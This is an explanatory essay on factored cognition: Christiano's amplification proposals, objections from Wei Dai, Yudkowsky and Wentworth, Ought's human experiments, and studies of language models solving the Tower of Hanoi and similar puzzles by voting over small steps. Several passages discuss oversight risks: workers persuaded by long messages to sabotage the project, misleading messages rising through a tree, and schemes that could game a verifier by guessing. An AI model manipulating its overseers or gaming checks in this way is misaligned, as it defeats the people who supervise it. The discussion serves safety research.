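The translation example comes from the researcher Wei Dai, and Christiano discusses it in *Universality and security amplification*. A translator has learned to translate by seeing many phrases in both languages, but may be able to use this knowledge only by translating. If so, the translator cannot split the job of translating a sentence into smaller jobs for other people.

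Whether this is an obstacle depends on how small the pieces have to be. If each worker may see a whole sentence, a tree of workers can translate a long novel. Christiano wants smaller pieces for safety, because a long, clever message might persuade a worker to sabotage the project. Short, common questions are easier to check in advance, and he thinks testers could try 100 million of them.

Christiano proposes splitting the sentence anyway and accepts that translations will get worse because no worker sees all of it. After enough rounds, the system may be unable to translate any French and able only to recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes it can still work out how to relearn French from outside sources, including human experts.

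Wei Dai objected that the system would lose not only French but also the knowledge people use, but can't spell out, when they interpret an ambiguous request or judge what someone would want. Without this knowledge, the system would take its instructions too literally. It could try to learn this knowledge from outside too, but then it is unclear what the tree adds to training a model on the same sources. Christiano's answer also moves the original dilemma from the tree to the outside learning, where long texts and conversations could mislead the system, while short extracts leave out much of what it needs to learn.

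Harth argues in *Intuition* that every way of splitting a question leaves a step that nobody can split. In a debate, a person has to judge the final statement, and in HCH, each person has to produce an answer from the answers to the subquestions. People do much of this without being aware of how they do it. If someone asks you for 8 × 5, you think "40" without noticing any calculation, and a chess professional may recognize a promising position in the same way. Harth calls these abilities primitives.

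A decomposition scheme can either help people acquire new primitives or rely on the ones they already have. People usually need long experience to acquire a new primitive, so workers with short tasks can't acquire most of them. Starting with experts helps, but the scheme can't extend their abilities much further.

Harth was responding to an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah about the mathematician Ramanujan. Ramanujan could answer a very hard problem at once and say only that the answer had to be a continued fraction. Such leaps are less of a problem if the person can justify the result afterwards. For example, a mathematician may feel sure that a statement is true and find a short proof two minutes later. The proof didn't make the mathematician sure, but other people can check it step by step.

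### Do the proposed remedies work?

Stuhlmüller mainly suggests asking about the method before splitting the problem. H first asks, "What approach should we take?" and then asks someone to carry out the answer. H can also ask how best to look for approaches. This would help with Lights Out, where players memorise long tables. If one helper noticed that button presses add modulo 2, any careful person could do the sums. It helps much less with general relativity, because nobody can carry out the obvious approach, "Learn calculus first", in a day.

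Another suggestion is for helpers to write down the concepts a reader of the textbook would form, turning each statement into a detailed record of its meaning. Later workers could then check whether one statement implies another without fully understanding either. Stuhlmüller compares this to early AI research, which tried and failed to capture knowledge in explicit symbols and rules. If helpers could write such records for general relativity, the obstacle would disappear.

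Mathematics in Lean comes fairly close to this, because an agent can use a theorem without knowing its proof. However, the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem already knew a great deal of mathematics and started from libraries that others had built, so their success doesn't show that workers new to a subject could write its concepts down.

The third remedy is to accept enormous amounts of computation, because distillation means nobody has to run the whole tree. In one of Stuhlmüller's examples, helpers work out what a sentence means from the meanings of all pairs of phrases in it. A sentence of 20 words contains 210 phrases of consecutive words, which form 21,945 pairs. The remedy could make a slow method usable, but someone still has to know how to combine the meanings of two phrases, and it does not help with the random function.

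All three remedies work best when a suitable procedure exists and the helpers can find it. Stuhlmüller notes that a tree can run any algorithm, so it fails to solve a problem only when the helpers can't come up with the right program through short tasks.

### Can a group understand what none of its members do?

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) describes workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by the end of it. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He chose this example because it has no everyday counterpart, unlike the second derivative, which people have some idea of from acceleration. The workers could carry out the steps of an intelligent program, but the intelligence would then come from the program rather than from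 them.

Yudkowsky considers this a problem for safety too. He calls the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without knowing the language. The person's tastes don't affect a restaurant order produced this way. Similarly, honest and well-meaning workers can't keep a plan harmless if none of them understands it.

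Christiano replied that his case for safety never depended on the assumption that well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't pursue harmful goals and combine them in ways that don't introduce any. On ability, he thought the two of them disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking. He wanted to settle this by finding and testing simple tasks on which they expected different results.

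AI systems have since invented new algorithms, such as the multiplication method that OpenAI published in October 2026. But these systems had learned far more mathematics than Yudkowsky's workers, so their inventions don't settle his question.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that businesses had already provided the evidence. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better contract than the two could together. An engineer who agreed with him recalled that the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, which someone who knows only about the laser is unlikely to think of.

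Wentworth also worries that some helpers in a huge tree might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The most persuasive of these messages would get furthest up the tree, whether or not they were true, even if everyone meant well.

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, replied that many problems in companies arise because employees want different things, which wouldn't apply to copies of one person. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Shah argued that a tree that reuses one model has to develop an elaborate way of working only once, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth accepted this but said that if the scheme depends on it, researchers should be testing such methods on people. Companies are therefore better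 evidence about people who haven't worked together before than about copies that share a well-practised method.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay experiment with programmers who were mostly new to working this way. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then left a shared document and the code for the next player. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require programming, and would take one player 20 to 90 minutes alone. In total, 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work.

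In a progress update with slightly lower totals, Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. One person could often have solved a problem in that time. But the players spread their time unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had relays of any length.

The longest relay had 41 players and made good progress but never reached the right answer, probably because of one wrong line of code. Nobody found the error, because a ten-minute turn was too short to understand both the problem and the program. One participant sometimes needed a whole turn just to read the notes, which could run to ten pages. They made the most progress when the notes included a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

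The organisers drew few conclusions. Most players had little practice and might have developed better strategies with time. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone, and the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results. Not everyone who saw promise in splitting problems was surprised by the failures. Before anyone played, Shah had predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long in a relay.

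In other sessions, Ought used a tree of questions instead of a relay. Seven to ten participants at a time worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours. Ought called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and expected that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time.

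### Judging answers instead of producing them

Ought then switched from splitting up the work of producing answers to splitting up the work of judging them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting any interesting task led to extremely large trees of subtasks, and that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. The switch partly avoids the translation problem. If an expert or a model can already translate a whole sentence, nobody needs to rebuild that skill from small tasks, but someone still has to tell a good translation from a bad one.

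In Ought's new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read it, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. Each question to the experts started another round with a new judge. One tree of questions was still unfinished after more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people. Ought later had the experts agree on a single branch to explore. It had also hoped that people would discover good strategies as they played, but many of the strategies they found suited only this game.

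In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested a simpler arrangement, with fixed arguments about film reviews:

1. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false.
2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against them.
3. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step.
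4. The method accepted the claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. People who saw a claim without its argument did no better than chance. At its best, the full method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it could detect some bad arguments.

That result is fragile because people gave widely different estimates for the same step. The outcome depended on which estimates counted and how high they had to be for a claim to be accepted, and Ought chose these settings after seeing the data. With two other settings, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with 49% of all claims. Arguments with subclaims also did not clearly outperform arguments with quotations alone, so the experiment doesn't show that further splitting helps.

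Some errors occurred because the evidence was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit the claim. Details elsewhere in the review showed that the characters were older and that one had graduated from college, but no short quotation conveyed this.

A favourable tone can be just as hard to quote. One review has a paragraph describing a series of small cruelties that the main character suffers. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive about the film, but no single sentence conveys much about whether the film is good, so a judge who sees only 200 characters of it can't tell. Ought expected larger trees to help, and they might if they can assemble such an impression from its parts.

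### What this means for choosing a test

In Ought's 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, staff said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have been a better test.

People can fail on large instances for quite different reasons, which is part of the difficulty. The search for 300 mutual friends takes too many steps, even though anyone can write down the method. People translate in a few seconds, using a method that nobody can write down. Drawing a short tour by eye is closer to translation, because much of the processing happens in the visual system.

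| Task | What the helpers lack | Would more helpers be enough? | Would bigger pieces or more time for each helper be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random function | Information | No | Yes, up to the new time limit |
| French sentence | A skill they can state in words | No | Yes, if a translator sees the whole sentence |
| Relativity textbook | Time to understand the subject | Only if they can put the concepts in writing | Yes, with years instead of a day |
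| 300 mutual friends | A fast method | No, except on slightly larger instances | No |

An experimenter should vary the number of helpers separately from how much each one sees and how long each one works. If giving each helper a few more minutes or sentences makes a task possible, the earlier failure was probably not caused by the need for a long search.

Before testing a tree, the experimenter can ask people who are good at small instances to write instructions, then check whether newcomers succeed by following them. Eterna's players could write down some of their rules, which a program then applied. If the newcomers fail even on small instances, a tree that relies on the same instructions will probably fail too, and its failure will be weak evidence of how well it would handle a skill that people can explain. Results can also mislead when people judge the answers, since a judge may reject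 a sound argument for lack of context or accept one whose flaw nobody can find.

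## Language models that split large puzzles into steps

The Tower of Hanoi takes no hidden skill or long training, so it avoids the difficulties of translation and general relativity. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. A newcomer can learn a method that works for any number of disks in a few minutes, but the language models of 2025 usually failed at around eight disks.

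### A short rule with a long answer

To move n disks from the first peg to the third:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the second peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the second peg to the third.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so you apply the rule again until only one disk is left. If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then T(1) = 1 and T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move to the third peg until all the others are on the second. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575, or about 12 days at one move per second.

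You can also work out any single move without listing the ones before it. You number the disks from the smallest up, write the number of the move in binary, and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so disk 3 moves. Each disk always travels round the pegs in the same direction, so you also know where it goes. The rule is the same for 20 disks as for three, and a single move is only slightly harder to work out, but the full list becomes unmanageable.

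### Where the models of 2025 failed

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. The other puzzles were:

- **Checker Jumping.** A row has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and a gap between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and can never move backwards.
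- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** Stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given pattern, one block at a time.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Size at which models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | Around 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
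| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks, for DeepSeek-R1 |

The length of the answer doesn't explain these differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. Claude was also inconsistent within Tower of Hanoi, making more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

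Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped. The researchers tried this on two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning until their accuracy was close to zero, and then wrote less, although most were far below their output limit. This decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

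### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In one of the quick replies to the study, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the study had mostly measured how much the models would write out. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before nine disks, so they didn't run out of room. Lawsen attributes these failures to models cutting long answers short, and the evidence includes one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

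Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. The models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the rule, but not that they could follow it for thousands of moves. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

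Lawsen also objects to two of the puzzles. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the original study counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. The Blocks World prompt asked for a solution with the fewest possible moves, which is NP-hard to find, but the checking program accepted any valid solution. The models may therefore have worked on a harder problem than the one the researchers scored.

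In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusions. They note that on the ten-disk puzzle, a model's first mistake usually came within about 100 moves, long before it reached any output limit.

The researchers also answered the objection that a long answer gives random sampling more chances to go wrong. A language model normally picks each token partly at random. With sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and failed completely only at nine disks. When the researchers turned sampling off, it failed completely at eight. So sampling wasn't the main cause of the failures. But a model can still make mistakes without sampling, so this test doesn't rule out that small errors build up over a long answer.

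Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, starting to have trouble at four disks. The copies mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

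On River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, so ranking the puzzles by number of pairs alone would put them in the wrong order. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, which keeps every pair together. Repeating this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so some people have to travel separately, and most ways of doing that break the rules.

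### What a sudden drop in accuracy shows

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, 3SAT and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy was high on easy puzzles but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, as the puzzles got harder. They think a model that follows a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests that the model is relying on rules of thumb instead.

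This inference is weak for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that follows the right rule and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. The drop looks abrupt when plotted against the number of disks, even though the model's method and error rate per move stay the same.

The checking programs can also contain errors. The rules that Utsho and colleagues give for Checker Jumping allow jumps only over a checker of the other colour, but their published checking program tests only that the cell in between is occupied, so it would accept some illegal solutions. This can't have caused the fall in accuracy, since the error would raise measured accuracy.

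Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula for errors in transformers on several tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. The formula assumes that small inaccuracies in attention add up until they cross a threshold. They asked models for the first part of a ten-disk solution and varied the number of moves. The prompt gave the binary rule for choosing which disk to move, and the disks had shuffled labels so that models couldn't rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, much as the formula predicts. They conclude that models fail on long puzzles because small errors accumulate, not because their reasoning collapses.

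Both groups therefore agree that models fail even when they have the algorithm, but they draw different conclusions. If accumulated errors cause the failures, shorter pieces and repeated checks should fix the problem. The next experiment tested this on a much larger puzzle.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that uses a separate call to a language model for every move. For each move, it does the following:

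1. It gives the model the rule, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next call.

With k = 3, MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. More expensive reasoning models had similar error rates on single moves, so using them would have brought little benefit.

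To see why voting is so effective, suppose that each call gives the right move with probability p and the same wrong move otherwise. Voting stops when one side is k votes ahead. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, there have been w + k right ones, and the probability of that exact sequence is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer wins, and the probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). Whatever w is, the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so this is also the ratio of the overall chances of winning and losing. The two chances add up to 1, so the chance of choosing the right move is

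1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a perfect run, this has to happen at every move, so the chance is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead needed, k | Perfect run if p = 0.99 | Perfect run if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | Practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Over 99.99% |

With p = 0.99, raising the required lead k from 3 to 4 takes about one more call per move and increases the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. Each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong choice about 99 times less likely, which is enough to offset the extra moves from six more disks. The required lead therefore grows in proportion to the number of disks, even though each added disk doubles the number of moves.

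The pieces have to be small for this to work. If a call makes 1,000 moves and each is 99% reliable, fewer than one answer in 20,000 is entirely correct, and two answers almost never match. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, pieces of that size would make the whole run over 10,000 times as expensive. But small pieces aren't enough by themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the puzzle a few moves at a time without voting to correct its mistakes, and it failed at around eight disks.

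MAKER has two important limits. First, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan separately from whether they can find one. Models suggest this strategy more often than any other, but the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle. Second, a short program would solve the puzzle with almost no computation.

Second, the formula assumes that mistakes in different calls are independent, which was nearly true. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. But in the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped reduce these shared errors. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter answers.

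### Moves that a model gets wrong every time

Voting is less reliable when mistakes aren't independent, as in Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several models the best strategy and asked for one move per call, with voting much like MAKER's. OpenAI's o4-mini failed with more than 11 checkers of each colour. With 12, the puzzle takes 168 moves, compared with the million that MAKER managed.

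Most of the moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each call, the formula gives it a 23% chance of winning the vote with k = 3 and a 2% chance with k = 10. One such error ruins the solution because every later move starts from the wrong position.

The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. When a red checker joined a long row of other red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Disks in the Tower of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them much easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, though they didn't test this. Similarly, when Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, it beat the larger Gemini 2.5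 Pro with an ordinary prompt at multiplication.

Pushkin and Abbé's own method, also called LEAD, gives the model more context when it seems unsure:

1. Ask for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, accept them.
2. If they disagree, ask for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and again from the previous one.
3. Discard any sequence that contradicts the moves already made.
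4. Let the remaining sequences vote on the current move until one answer leads by three.

Starting earlier matters because a move can be easier in the middle of a sequence. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move with 15 checkers right 50% of the time when asked for it directly, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

With o4-mini, LEAD solved the puzzle with 13 checkers in 76% of attempts. It never succeeded when each move relied only on sequences from the current position. With 12 checkers, LEAD used about 5.6 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.3 million for ordinary voting. It can also miss a hard move if the first few answers all contain the same mistake. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, this happened so often that the researchers had to raise the number of initial votes to 70.

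The hard moves differed from model to model, so a vote among different models might remove many of the errors that one model repeats. Repeated errors would also make average accuracy per step a misleading way to judge a scheme. A model could be right on 99% of moves either because each has a 1% chance of error or because it always fails on one in 100, and voting among that model's own answers would remove only the first kind of error.

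GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and it ran at a low reasoning setting. The strongest models of December 2026 may well solve larger puzzles, so the sizes reported here are more useful for showing how models fail than for estimating current limits.

### Small networks trained on the puzzles

Researchers can also train a small network on the puzzle itself instead of splitting the puzzle for a general model. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, did this for the same four puzzles as the Apple study. Their benchmark, RecurrReason, contains 10,817 puzzles with their shortest solutions. They trained two older kinds of language model, T5 and GPT-2, to predict the next position in puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, then tested them on sizes 8 to 10.

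| Puzzle | Best result on new puzzles, sizes 1–7 | Best result, sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 97% | 81% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11% | 0% |
| Checker Jumping | 1% | 0.1% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

The networks solved only a few Checker Jumping puzzles, all of which started in the solved position, and only the one-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Mannem and colleagues attribute the success on Blocks World partly to its short solutions and partly to its simple rules, since you can tell whether a block may move by looking at the top of its stack. In River Crossing, by contrast, each trip can break a rule on either bank.

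Solution length can't fully explain the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because two disks take only three moves. The networks may have had too few examples, since the benchmark has just 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, of sizes 1 to 7, compared with 549 for Blocks World. However, the networks also failed to learn Checker Jumping, which had 2,700 examples.

Other small networks work on the whole puzzle at once and revise their answer repeatedly. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents one called GRAM, which has 10 million parameters. It adds randomness to each revision, so its attempts at the same puzzle can differ. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles with few clues, GRAM solved 86.6% in one attempt. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised this to 96.1%. TRM, an earlier network without this randomness, reached 92.1% with nearly the same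 amount of computation spent on more revisions.

GRAM votes on complete grids, which works because each attempt is likely to be entirely correct. Voting on complete solutions would fail for a puzzle that takes a million moves, because an attempt is unlikely to get every move right. For Sudoku, voting is unnecessary because a program can check each grid and keep any that is correct.

All the Sudoku grids were 9×9, so these results show little about how accuracy changes with puzzle size. Baek and colleagues also tested two sizes of another puzzle, in which the network places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. GRAM's accuracy in one attempt fell from 99.5% on an 8×8 board to 89.7% on a 10×10 board, while TRM's fell from 67% to 18%. The larger puzzles also had more solutions, an average of 2.93 instead of 1.65. A network that always gives the same answer to a given puzzle has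 trouble learning from examples with several right answers, so the extra solutions, rather than the larger board, may explain part of TRM's fall.

### Letting models choose how to split a problem

In all the MAKER and LEAD experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues also sketch a more general version of MAKER, in which some calls to the language model propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and other calls vote on the proposals. The system splits the smaller tasks in the same way until they are easy enough to answer directly, then votes on how to combine the answers.

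Meyerson and colleagues report promising results from preliminary tests on multiplying large numbers. But textbooks already give good ways to split a multiplication, so the tests don't show whether models can find a good split for a problem that nobody has divided before. The researchers also leave open whether some important problems have no suitable split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

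Voting is also less suited to choosing a plan than to choosing a move. Two calls that find the right disk to move will give the same answer, but two good plans can differ and split the vote. The most common plan may also be a poor one. On a 20×20 Lights Out board, most calls might propose using the table that players memorise, outvoting the one call whose plan uses the fact that the table's rows can be added together.

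Pushkin and Abbé let each model determine how many moves it could make in one call, then restarted it from the position it had reached. Most models did worse this way than with one move per call. GPT-5.2 did better on the larger Checker Jumping boards, probably because it reached some of the hard moves in the middle of a sequence. The best number of moves per call therefore depends on the model.

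### How reliable the easy steps are

A scheme that splits a problem into steps can't be more reliable than its least reliable necessary step. If one necessary step still fails half the time after voting, the whole scheme fails at least half the time.

A high score on separate easy questions can hide this problem. A model that answers 97% of them correctly on a single try has only a 5% chance of completing a chain of 100 such steps without a mistake. If the errors are independent, voting until one answer leads by five votes would be enough even for a million steps, but voting won't help if the model always fails the same 3%.

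Asking each question several times can tell these cases apart. Over five tries, a model with independent errors would get only about 86% of the questions right every time, while one that always failed the same 3% would get 97% right every time. Pushkin and Abbé similarly found the hard moves in Checker Jumping by asking for each move 50 times.

This test needs an answer key, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer looks just as consistent as one that is always right. A program can work out the right answer to every step of these puzzles, but nobody has a key for many of the steps in a question about transport policy.

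## Choosing a problem family and scoring a scheme on it

An answer key is only one of the things an experimenter needs to test a decomposition scheme. A family makes an informative test if it meets six conditions:

1. The instance size, n, can rise in small steps, so that the results show how quickly performance falls.
2. A verifier can check every answer, but the scheme can't use it. With access to the verifier, a scheme could keep guessing until an answer passed, which nobody can do with a question about transport policy.
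3. Researchers have measured people's performance at several sizes.
4. Researchers know why people fail on large instances. Extra helpers can make up for a limited memory, for example, but not for an exponential search.
5. Some method succeeds on large instances. Otherwise, a scheme's failure proves nothing.
6. The scheme can't recall the answer from its training data or pass the instance to a standard solver.

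Conditions 5 and 6 are hard to meet together, because a programmer can usually turn a method that works on large instances into a solver. One way round this is to invent a new family, as *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does with ScaleLogic, a program that generates logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about made-up properties and asks which of several statements follows from them. The program first builds a full proof of every statement, then breaks all but one by removing or reversing a randomly chosen fact or rule. The statements look alike until someone works through the proofs, so there are few shortcuts. A suitable solver needs time proportional only to the length of the proof, and the experimenter can make the proof one step deeper at a time. ScaleLogic comes without human results, though, so it doesn't meet condition 3.

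### Eight families compared

The table applies the six conditions to families that people or AI systems have already worked on.

| Family | Size rises smoothly | Reliable verifier can be withheld | Human results at several sizes | Cause of human failure known | Large instances solvable | No ready-made shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shortest tours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
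| Sliding tiles | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Sudoku | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Tower of Hanoi | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ramsey-type proofs | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| RNA design | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Large programs | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Anyone who knows the rules of Lights Out, Sudoku or the Tower of Hanoi can check a finished solution, so the experimenter can't withhold the verifier from the scheme. Lights Out is otherwise a good test of whether a scheme can find a better method than the table people memorise, but some boards, such as 9×9, are far easier than smaller ones, and the better method, Gaussian elimination, is well known.

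Finding the shortest tour through a set of dots is the best problem family overall. A scheme can measure its own tour but can't easily determine whether a shorter one exists, and the experimenter can keep the best known length secret. People have been tested on up to 120 dots. Researchers still disagree about how people draw such good tours. Programs that draw better ones are available to download.

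People rarely fail at sliding-tile puzzles, even large ones, if any solution counts. If only the shortest solution counts, the scheme can't check that its answer is the shortest, but nobody has a fast method for finding the shortest solution on large boards.

Sudoku grids normally jump from 9×9 to 16×16 and 25×25, and each jump adds new symbols, so a test of size can also become a test of handling unfamiliar symbols. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), two networks trained on 9×9 grids couldn't process larger ones because they had no way to represent the extra symbols. A third network, designed to treat all symbols alike, got about half the cells right at 16×16 but solved none of the larger grids. Sudoku solvers can handle many large grids, but may not handle the worst cases.

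Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the solution, but an experimenter can vary the length in smaller steps by asking for only the first part of the solution, as Raju and Netrapalli did. It is easy to explain why people struggle with long solutions, but the puzzle can't test whether a scheme can discover the rule for solving it, because that rule is too well known.

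Ramsey-type proofs make a poor test because the problem has a short solution for groups of four but is unsolved for groups of five. The history of mathematics also doesn't measure how people perform at each size. A scheme that found R(5,5) would be very impressive, but failing to find it wouldn't show that a scheme is worse than people, since no one has found it.

For RNA design, the length of the molecule is at best a rough guide to difficulty, because short stems can make a small target harder than a large one. An experimenter can generate new targets and withhold the simulator that scores designs, but the simulator is imperfect. The human results come from a community of players rather than from individuals.

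Size is a similarly unreliable measure of difficulty for large programs, because 10,000 lines of tangled code can be harder to divide than 100,000 lines of separate parts. Hidden tests can serve as a verifier, though they miss some faults. Teams of people have built many such programs, but comparisons with human effort mostly rest on estimates. The original code may also be in the model's training data.

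An experimenter can fix some of these weaknesses by changing the rules. In one version, there are n buttons and n lights, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether that button toggles that light. The experimenter can then increase n by one at a time, and solvers can't chase the lights down the board because there are no rows. A person who doesn't notice that presses add modulo 2 has to try up to 2ⁿ combinations, while Gaussian elimination still takes about n³ steps.

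Instead of asking for a solution, the experimenter can ask whether a starting position has one. Pressing buttons can show that a solution exists, but ruling one out this way requires trying every combination. The experimenter can use elimination to get the answer in either case. About 71% of large random wirings have some positions with no solution, so suitable puzzles are easy to generate. If half the positions in the test have a solution, guessing gets 20 questions in a row right about once in a million attempts.

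Getting human results for this puzzle would require new experiments. A model may still recognise the puzzle as linear algebra and write a ten-line program to solve it, so a high score needs a baseline for comparison.

### What to compare a scheme with

Suppose a scheme answers 95% of the random-wiring questions correctly at n = 40. Several things other than good splitting could explain this score, and each comparison in the table tests one of them.

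| Comparison | How to run it | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
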